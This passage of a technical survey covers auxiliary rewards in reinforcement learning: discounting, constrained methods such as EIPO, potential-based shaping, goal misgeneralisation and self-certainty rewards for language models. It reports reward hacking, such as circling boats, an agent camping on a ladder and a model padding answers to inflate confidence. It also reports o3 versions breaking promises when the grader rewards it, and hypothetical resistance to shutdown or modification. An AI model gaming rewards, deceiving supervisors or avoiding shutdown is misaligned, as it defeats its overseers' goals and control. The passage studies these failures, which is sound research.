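| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice and puts off work again, so they always play, which is the worst of the four plans.

An agent that adds the estimates of two value functions at each step would learn to do the same. Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so playing now is ahead by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 whatever the agent expects to do later.

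Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. Under some technical conditions, if objectives can have different discount factors, no method of combining them can meet three requirements. First, the individual and combined preferences must all satisfy the conditions for expected utility. Second, the combined preferences must rank two options equally whenever every individual objective does. Third, the combined preferences must be dynamically consistent, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans is the same as tomorrow's.

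The proof starts from a result by the economist John Harsanyi. Given the first two requirements, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every situation. Dynamic consistency then means that the combined preferences have their own discount factor. If two plans differ only in designer reward, postponing both by one step multiplies the difference in their values by 0.99. If they differ only in auxiliary reward, the difference is multiplied by 0.9. The combined discount factor would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible.

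Equal discount factors avoid the contradiction, but they would not be enough for Burda and colleagues' agent. Its return from the designer's reward stops at the end of each game, which in effect sets the discount factor to 0 at that point, while its return from the bonus continues into the next game. So the two rewards would still be discounted differently even if both used a discount factor of 0.99 during play.

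Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. At every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the earlier example, the designer's weight is 0.904 by step 10 and the auxiliary weight is 0.349, so 2 auxiliary units count for 0.697 and the agent keeps to its original plan. The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because the same event counts for less the later it happens, but the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective.

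This makes the agent consistent by letting its initial preferences control everything it does later. Pitis considers this a serious drawback and suggests letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. Keeping the initial preferences in control also suits exploration badly, because by step 50 the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the designer's weight has fallen below 1% of its starting value, even if the agent has just reached a part of the world it has never seen.

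How much the theorem matters depends on what the auxiliary reward is for. Pitis's requirements assume that each objective matters in its own right. A novelty bonus added only to help the agent learn does not, and an agent with inconsistent preferences may still score highest on the designer's objective. Burda and colleagues' scores suggest that such an agent can do well. But the designer can no longer treat the composite as a single goal. Standard guarantees, such as the convergence of Q-learning, assume one reward and one discount factor, and they do not carry over to a sum of two returns with different discount factors.

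### A constraint in place of a weight

Even with a shared discount factor, the designer has to choose β. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers typically still set β by hand and keep it constant, although the best value may vary between tasks, stages of training and states.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replace this choice with a constraint. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest composite return among those that earn the maximum designer reward. On the ring with a television over the first square, this constraint rules out watching the television for ever, however large the bonus.

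The agent does not know in advance how much designer reward is possible, so EIPO trains a second policy to find out. The "extrinsic" policy tries to maximise the designer's reward alone, while the "mixed" policy learns from

(1 + α)·r_designer + r_auxiliary

where α is at least 0 and changes during training. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The mixed policy acts in the environment, and the extrinsic policy learns from the resulting experience. In this way, it can benefit from discoveries that the bonus has encouraged.
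2. When the algorithm's objective stops improving, the policies swap roles. The extrinsic policy acts and the mixed policy learns.
3. When this stage stops making progress too, the algorithm estimates how much designer reward each policy earns.
4. If the mixed policy earns less, α goes up and the designer's reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns more, α goes down and the bonus gains influence.

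Each policy learns from the other's experience, which is reliable only if the two behave similarly. The algorithm therefore limits how far one policy can move from the other in an update.

On the ring, watching the television averages 0.5 units of bonus per step, and walking averages 0.25 units of designer reward. With α = 0, the mixed policy watches the television. Once the extrinsic policy has learned to walk, the mixed policy earns 0.25 less designer reward per step than the extrinsic policy, so α rises. When α passes 1, the weighted reward for walking exceeds 0.5 per step, and the mixed policy leaves the television. The designer did not have to know this threshold, which is the same as before because α = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5.

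Chen and colleagues built a similar trap in a small navigation task. The designer's reward was at the top of a map, while objects that kept changing position made the bottom corridor look new in every episode. Random network distillation with a fixed weight did worse than no bonus because the corridor distracted the agent. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first half-million frames, which encouraged exploration, and rose after about a million, when the agent had found the reward.

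The methods were then compared on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. The main measure was the probability, across all the games, that one method outscores another. Random network distillation had a 49% probability of outscoring PPO without a bonus, no better than chance. EIPO with the same bonus had a 65% probability of outscoring PPO, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 67%. EIPO also had a 59% probability of outscoring a version whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule.

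EIPO's improvement came mainly from avoiding the harm an auxiliary reward can do. On the games where random network distillation beat PPO, EIPO's average score relative to PPO's was 436, against 427 for the best version with a weighted sum. The confidence intervals were so wide that this difference means little.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the best fixed weight for each game in a smaller selection, and EIPO still did better. This suggests that the best weight changes during training. In most games α rose over time, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end, just as the score jumped. A fixed schedule that reduces the bonus would have lowered the bonus's relative weight at that point instead of raising it.

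EIPO still requires the designer to set the starting value of α and the rate at which it changes. The same settings worked for all 61 games with random network distillation, but preliminary tests with the intrinsic curiosity module gave less consistent gains. The algorithm also enforces the constraint only approximately, because it compares the mixed policy with the best policy it has found so far, which is easy to match if it earns no reward.

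### Which policy should the agent have to beat?

In robotics, the task reward may be a rare signal of success, so the reference policy may earn nothing. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) adapts EIPO to this case. Its auxiliary rewards are heuristics, which express a person's ideas about how to do the task, such as walking with a human gait. An agent that learns from the heuristic alone often does better at the task than one that learns from the task reward alone. The paper's method, HEPO, therefore requires the final policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the heuristic.

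HEPO is also simpler to run. Each policy collects half of the experience in each round and learns from all of it, so the algorithm does not need a rule for switching between them. Lee and colleagues report that HEPO outperformed PPO on simulated robot tasks whose heuristics experts had carefully designed. They also asked non-experts to write heuristics. PPO often failed with these, while HEPO reached the performance that expert heuristics usually give.

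HEPO's constraint is weak when the auxiliary reward has little to do with the task. On the ring with the television, a policy trained only on the bonus watches the television forever and completes no laps. The constraint then requires the agent to complete at least zero laps, so the agent can satisfy it by watching too. If α starts at 0, it stays there, because neither policy earns any designer reward, and watching remains the best policy. EIPO's constraint prevents this as long as its extrinsic policy has learned to walk. HEPO therefore suits an auxiliary reward that already leads to reasonable performance, while EIPO's reference is safer for curiosity bonuses, which may reward behaviour unrelated to the task.

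### Can a constraint be turned back into a sum?

The two rewards can sometimes be added into one number. On the ring, any fixed weight β below 0.5 gives the same best policy as EIPO's constraint. In any finite world with a fixed auxiliary reward and a shared discount factor, a small enough weight also does this, because it can only break ties between policies that are equally good for the designer. But such a weight may be too small to help the agent explore. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the usual weighted sum as a relaxed version of a constrained problem in which the agent must reach a set level of exploration.

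In general, though, Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate the conditions for having a reward at all. Suppose a designer wants as much of one reward as possible, provided that the expected amount of a second reward is not negative. The options are:

| Option | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. A coin toss between A and C gives an expected 0.5 of each reward. A coin toss between B and C gives an expected 1 of the first reward and 0 of the second, which meets the constraint, so the designer prefers the coin toss that includes B. These preferences violate independence, so no single reward can represent them, however the designer weights its parts.

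## When does an auxiliary reward leave the best policy unchanged?

If an auxiliary reward cannot change which policy is best, the designer does not need a constraint or a carefully chosen weight. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies the rewards that have this property, called policy invariance, and traces some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack it.

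*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes one such failure. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short path on which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. Stepping forward and then back gives a net reward of 1, so without discounting an agent can repeat this forever and collect more than it would by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back prevents this, because it cancels the bonus for stepping forward.

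### The theorem and its proof

Potential-based shaping applies this idea to any environment. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues prove that adding F to the designer's reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Without discounting, the result holds only if every policy eventually reaches an end state and that state's potential is 0.

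One way to prove this, which Sorg uses, is to add up the shaping rewards along a path. For three steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel out. As the path gets longer, the power of γ in front of the last potential shrinks towards 0, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the designer's reward.

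In the television example, let the first square have a potential of 5 and the others 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are as follows:

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| From the fourth square to the first | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Staying on the first square | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| From the first square to the second | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Any other step | 0 |

An agent that arrives at the television and stays forever receives 4.5 at once and then loses 0.5 on every step. The discounted losses add up to 4.5, so the total is 0. If it leaves on the next step instead, it loses 5, or 4.5 after discounting, and the total is again 0. For an agent that starts on the first square, shaping lowers the value of walking from 2.12 to −2.88 and the value of watching from 0 to −5. Walking is still ahead by 2.12, and its lead would be the same if the potential were 500.

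### Why no other form is safe in general

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse. If a shaping reward does not have this form, it makes the agent prefer a worse policy in at least one environment and task.

The original television bonus cannot come from a potential. It gives 0.5 for staying on the first square and 0 for every other step. To match the rewards for staying put, the potential would have to be 0 on the fourth square and −5 on the first, because 0.9 × (−5) − (−5) = 0.5. Stepping from the fourth square to the first would then give 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, but the bonus gives 0 for that step.

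An auxiliary reward that is not potential-based can change the best policy. Suppose two routes lead from a state to an end state with a potential of 0, one directly and one through a third state. A potential-based reward adds the same discounted total to both routes, but any other auxiliary reward adds different totals to the two routes in some such pair. If it adds 1 more to the longer route, one can construct a task in which the designer's reward favours the direct route by 0.5. With the bonus, the agent then prefers the longer route by 0.5. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the intuition for the undiscounted case that the bonus must add up to zero around every cycle.

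*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends both halves of the theorem to several players, each with its own potential. The auxiliary rewards then leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The converse concerns a guarantee for all tasks, so a bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, the television bonus is not potential-based, but with a weight of 0.2, walking remains the best policy on the ring. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies. A designer needs some knowledge of the task to use this larger set, but can use a potential safely without any.

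### The same effect without any extra reward

A potential can change how quickly an agent finds the best policy without changing which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s in its table. If the agents have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

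The proof is by induction. Suppose both agents' tables have changed by the same amounts so far. The first agent's next correction contains the shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second agent's correction contains the same two terms, because its entries for s′ and s already include Φ(s′) and Φ(s), and the correction multiplies the first entry by γ and subtracts the second. The next change is therefore also the same.

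The two agents' entries always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing entries, as they do with greedy choice, ε-greedy exploration and softmax, which picks higher-valued actions more often. Wiewiora concludes that in an environment with discrete states, the designer should just set the initial values. With continuous states, a potential may still be more convenient.

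The equivalence explains how a bad potential wastes time. With a potential of 5 on the television's square, the second agent's entries for staying there and for walking on both start at 5. If it walks on once, the entry for walking on drops to 4.5 with the usual step size of 0.1. When the agent comes back, staying has the higher entry, and each step of staying lowers that entry by only 1%. If the agent always takes the higher-valued action, it stays for 11 steps before it moves on. Learning eventually removes this mistake, but it does not remove the one caused by the ordinary television bonus when the bonus has a high weight.

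It also explains why adding a constant to the designer's reward can make an agent explore more. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.1 from every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of 1. This is equivalent to starting every entry 1 unit higher, which favours untried actions. Wiewiora points out that when the task is to reach a goal, an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find it, while high initial values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise find that the usefulness of shaping depends on the initial values and on the task's own rewards, and show how to improve it by shifting the whole potential.

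The ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. On the plain ring, these values are about 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91. With them as potentials, every step forward has a combined reward of 0 and standing still has one between −0.29 and −0.21, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would walk at once. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task, so in practice designers have to estimate them. In a grid world where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step has a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal therefore had a potential of −10.

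### Why intrinsic rewards do not fit

With a count-based bonus, the agent gains reward for reaching an unfamiliar state and loses none when it leaves. The bonus also shrinks with each visit, so no fixed potential can produce it. A bonus for prediction error also changes whenever the agent's model does.

A designer could use novelty as the potential instead of adding it directly to the reward, but then the potential changes while the agent learns. Suppose the first square has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and this falls to 3 while the agent is there. Arriving adds 4.5 to the agent's reward. If leaving subtracts 3, the agent has gained 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8. If the potential then recovers while the agent is away, as it would with a recency measure, the agent can repeat the gain on every lap.

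Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko solved this problem in 2012 by attaching a time to each potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrives in s′. Leaving the first square now subtracts 5 from the reward, the potential when the agent arrived, so the gain disappears. Forbes and colleagues (2024) note in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that Devlin and Kudenko also proved that one cannot replace these changing potentials with initial values in Wiewiora's way. This makes sense, since the initial table cannot contain information that arrives later.

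When an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the last potential in the sum has no later step to cancel it, so an agent with four-step episodes would gain 0.9⁴ × 5, or 3.28, by finishing in front of the television. Marek Grześ corrected this by setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode.

### Paying the bonus back

These repairs require the designer to start from a potential. Most intrinsic rewards are bonuses that weren't built from one, so Forbes and colleagues convert them into a potential-based form. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual and then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode.

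Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of its first three steps, for a discounted total of 2.71. A penalty of 3.72 on the fourth step cancels these bonuses, so the discounted total over the episode is 0, whatever the agent has done. A second version of PBIM also accounts for the average bonus under the current policy.

The conversion assumes that a bonus does not depend on what the agent does afterwards. A designer who watches a whole episode before awarding bonuses for its earlier steps would violate this assumption. At every step, the shaping reward the agent can still expect must depend only on what has already happened. Otherwise, the agent's next action could change it.

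*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by the same group, generalises PBIM to a family of conversions called generalized reward matching. It proves that this family includes every potential-based method that preserves the optimal policies.

The guarantee can require very large penalties in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000. Once an agent has learned to expect the penalty, the bonus gives it no net incentive, so the bonus encourages exploration only before then. That may be when exploration is useful, but the benefit depends on how the agent learns, which the theorem does not cover.

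*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the bonuses come to the same total whatever the agent does. That requirement is stricter than invariance needs, because the total can depend on the agent's actions as long as the best actions remain the best. On the ring, a bonus of 0.1 for every step forward adds 1 to the value of walking for ever and nothing to the value of standing still, but it is harmless because walking was already the best policy. To apply the weaker condition, however, an algorithm has to identify the best actions under the designer's reward. During learning it has only estimates of which actions these are, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

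A designer can also reduce the weight of the bonus to zero during training, so that by the end the agent is trained only on the designer's reward. The bonus then stops helping, even if the agent still needs to explore.

All these guarantees assume an idealised learner. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines when they still hold with the techniques used in deep reinforcement learning, including replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse, and reward normalisation. Both can interfere with the cancellation. A replayed step may carry a bonus calculated from an outdated potential, and normalisation may rescale a penalty differently from the bonus it is meant to cancel. Bahrpeyma also considers it an open question how fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner.

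### Is invariance the right requirement?

Sorg objects that the theorem guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same, and an agent with too little time or computing power may never reach that policy. For such an agent, the designer may do better with a reward that changes which policy is best.

Sorg illustrates this with a 6 × 6 grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. To the designer, eating a worm is worth 0.04 and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can get a fish only by carrying an uneaten worm to it. Sorg searched for the best reward for a Q-learning agent with lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The reward could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing.

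For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, the opposite of the designer's ranking. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, which left too little time to make up for what it had missed. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms, which kept the agent from eating the worms it needed as bait. With the designer's reward, even after Sorg added the best constant to it, the agent switched to fish only when its lifetime was at least 40,000 steps.

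The case for invariance is that a reward chosen for a weak agent can hold back a stronger one. The reward Sorg found for 25,000 steps keeps the agent eating worms at 0.04 per step however long it lives. On the ring with the ordinary television bonus and β = 1, an agent that moves at random completes 0.125 laps per step, while one that maximises the composite reward perfectly completes none. With a potential-based reward, any increase in the shaped return from a given starting state is an equal increase in the designer's objective. Parr points out that a terrible potential can slow learning and misdirect exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy does not change.

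An agent can be limited without needing a different best policy. If its only weakness is planning too few steps ahead, the ideal potential corrects this completely by supplying the value of everything beyond the last step of the plan, as Sorg accepts. The ideal potential would also teach the fishing agent quickly, since each wrong action would look bad as soon as the agent tried it. Sorg's search did not include such potentials, so although reversing the designer's ranking was best among some very simple rewards, the experiment does not show that a slow learner needs its preferences reversed.

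If an agent plans far ahead with a wrong model, however, the theorem applies inside that model just as it does in the real environment, so a fixed potential over the agent's observations leaves its best plans unchanged. The forager that kept returning to an empty corridor was such an agent. No potential of this kind could have stopped it from returning, but the recency bonus did, by changing which plan was best.

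Planners that rely on samples, such as Sparse Sampling, fall in between. Sparse Sampling estimates an action's value from a few randomly drawn outcomes. These estimates are noisy, and because the planner keeps choosing the largest, it tends to overestimate. The errors occur throughout a plan, but a potential can adjust the plan's value only at its start and end. Two plans that start and finish in the same states after the same number of steps therefore receive the same total shaping reward, even if the planner makes serious mistakes in states along one of them. Sorg proves that general rewards can distinguish between such plans, while potentials cannot.

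Sorg compared general rewards with potentials in 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits that sent the agent back to the start. The agent's moves sometimes went sideways, and it sampled two outcomes for each action when planning. General rewards produced more successful agents than potentials at every planning depth he tried. They also did better in mazes where moves never failed, using another planner, UCT, which samples whole paths. The maze comparison favoured general rewards because they had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, while a potential had only one number per state. In the board game Othello, Sorg therefore built both kinds of reward from the same 64 features, one for each square of the board, and reports that general rewards were better there too.

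The choice therefore depends on whether the agent's limits will last. If the designer knows that the agent will keep its faulty model or its small number of samples, the policy that would be best for an unlimited agent matters little, and requiring invariance may rule out the most useful rewards. If the agent will get more training, a better model or more computing power, a reward that changes the best policy may eventually lead it to complete fewer laps or catch fewer fish than it could. Inexperience is the clearest example of a temporary limit, and novelty bonuses usually address it. Invariance is a reasonable requirement for these bonuses, provided that the agent still explores enough when the bonus is later subtracted from its reward.

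## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end?

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something they want because it leads to something else. For example, health may be a terminal goal and eating vegetables an instrumental one. Many auxiliary rewards are for instrumental goals, such as exploring or learning skills, but the learning algorithm optimizes for them as if they were terminal.

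On the ring of four squares, suppose the designer adds a bonus b for every step that begins on the fourth square. Walking then averages (1 + b)/4 per step, while standing on the fourth square forever averages b, so standing there earns more once b exceeds 1/3. On a longer ring, a smaller bonus is enough to stop the agent from completing laps. With 100 squares, the threshold is 1/99.

### How small can the bonus be?

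Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an example with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. When the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

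The designer judges the agent by its average reward per step. The best policy is to always move on, which averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1.

Suppose the agent's reward differs from the designer's only at the instrumental goal, where it is 5 instead of −1. A round trip earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays there and gets the worst possible score by the designer's objective. Any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect, even though the terminal goal gives 100.

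Marklund and colleagues trace such errors to conflating reward with value. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because it is one step from the terminal goal. They say that a reward function conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the designer's reward and V is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward. The table sets the value of the common state to 0.

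| State | Designer's reward | Value | Mixture with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The mixture looks almost the same as the designer's reward, but staying at the instrumental goal now earns 1.9 per step, while a round trip earns only 1.0. In this example, the best policy changes once β passes about 0.02.

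Their main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.03, this means ε < 0.01 and M > 10,000. These limits are cautious, since M = 100 was enough in the example.

In the theorem, the choice of environment depends on β. In any one environment of this kind, a small enough β does no harm, but to calculate how small it must be, a designer has to know how rarely the agent can reach the terminal goal.

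Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. The first property keeps the average reward of the intended policy low, and the second lets the agent collect its bonus elsewhere while earning less of the reward the designer wants.

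This helps to explain why some intrinsic rewards are riskier than others. In a finite world, the average count-based bonus per step falls towards 0 wherever the agent goes, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward has no reason to stay at an instrumental goal for this bonus. A fixed bonus for a subgoal can keep the agent there, as can the prediction-error bonus from the flickering television. A potential-based reward avoids the problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

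### Where conflation comes from

Designers often conflate means with ends when they reward progress. Marklund and colleagues recall a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. The agent received rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing the lap.

Conflation can also arise when an algorithm learns the reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm treats the clip they prefer as the one with more reward. But people also consider what each clip will lead to. Suppose one clip ends at the instrumental goal and the other in the common state. A person who thinks ahead will usually choose the first, although its immediate reward is lower. The algorithm then assigns a high reward to the instrumental goal.

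Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if the clips are single steps from the same state and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states. Conflation is then complete (β = 1). In their example with ε = 0.01, the agent stays at the instrumental goal as long as M is above about 1.01. They expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value.

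They see a real case in 2018 experiments by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. This fits both properties, since finishing the level ends the game, while the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely. But this is an interpretation of a recorded game, and nobody varied the amount of conflation to see whether the behaviour changed.

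Two further cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn a reward for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, an early step in treatment. A cured patient would bring it no more reward, so it could earn the most by repeating that step indefinitely. Similarly, if a person wants a system to shut down and it is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it could collect more reward by staying on. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions.

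### Is the reward the agent's goal?

All of this assumes that the agent maximises its reward. The argument for separating the agent's goals from the designer's depends on the same assumption, because it equates the agent's goals with its reward. The assumption is almost literally true of Sorg's planning agents, which use the reward function to compare possible futures every time they act.

It is unclear whether a neural network that has learned a policy treats a rewarded means as an end. During training, the algorithm uses rewards to make some actions more likely and others less likely. Afterwards, the network chooses actions without receiving any reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming what the policy aims at. A network can behave in ways that earn high reward without representing reward.

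The word "goal" can therefore refer to the designer's objective, to the reward signal, or to whatever the trained policy pursues. On the ring, the designer wants laps, the reward comes from a lap counter, and the policy may have learned to complete laps, to step forward or to make the counter go up. All three produce the same behaviour in training, but they can come apart in a new environment:

| Learned goal | Training ring | A button also advances the counter | The way forward leads off the ring, and a side path completes the lap |
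|---|---|---|---|
| Complete laps | Walks | Walks | Takes the side path |
| Step forward | Walks | Walks | Leaves the ring |
| Advance the counter | Walks | Presses the button | Takes the side path |

Lauro Langosco and others demonstrated this kind of failure in 2022 with CoinRun, a game that rewarded the agent for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for something other than getting the coin.

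### What do reward-trained language models pursue?

More recent evidence suggests that some language models come to pursue something close to the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The paper examines whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed would be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

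The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model, each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers completing the task. The researchers put this information in training documents because a model might recognise a statement in its instructions as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

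The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other.

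Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

To a developer, the grader's approval is only a means of getting good work out of the model. Højmark and colleagues call a model a terminal reward-seeker if it treats this approval as an end. An instrumental reward-seeker pursues approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two, since both would do what the grader rewards while being graded. They also think a model may seek reward on one kind of task and not on another. The results from o3 come from versions that had not finished training.

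CoinRun and o3 support different conclusions about what a policy learns to pursue, so a designer cannot infer this from the reward function alone. This difficulty affects the vocabulary of the optimal reward problem more than its method. The method scores only behaviour, so the score is valid whatever the agent is pursuing, but it covers only the environments that the designer tests. If the coin is always on the right in those environments, the search cannot favour a reward that teaches the agent to look for coins.

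### Rewarding a language model for confidence

Some language models now learn from intrinsic rewards. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several answers to each problem, and the GRPO algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score normally comes from checking the answers against known solutions, which are expensive to produce.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the check with a measure of the model's own confidence. Their method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) are from equal, averaged over the whole answer. With four possible tokens, self-certainty is 0 when the probabilities are equal, 0.43 when they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 when they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

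They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500), on writing code (LiveCodeBench) and on reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O):

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
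| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the mathematics results as matching those from training on correct answers, although they are two to three points lower. The coding results are clearly better. In mathematics, the self-certainty model reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500 after only ten training steps, slightly above its final scores.

The reward was also easy to exploit. When a fixed copy of the original model measured the confidence, the model in training learned by about step 100 to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty, but its accuracy collapsed. Training was stable when the measure came from the current model and changed with it. With larger models, however, training collapsed at the very start under the original settings, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the instructions, reduce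 the learning rate and sample more answers.

### Why do the gains fade?

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two related rewards with a similar set-up. They argue that all three make the model's choice of words less random. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained for self-certainty, its MATH500 score rose from 52.4% to 58.3% by step 20, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. A version that had already learned to follow instructions never improved, and its score fell from 63.6% to 49.6%.

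Most of the early gain came from formatting. The model had to put its final answer in a box, and the researchers counted correct answers with and without this requirement on about 500 problems:

| Training step | Correct answers | Correct and in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

By step 20, the model solved no more problems than before but presented nearly all its solutions properly. By step 40, it solved fewer. (The paper's text gives 235 for the last count of correct answers, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong ones.)

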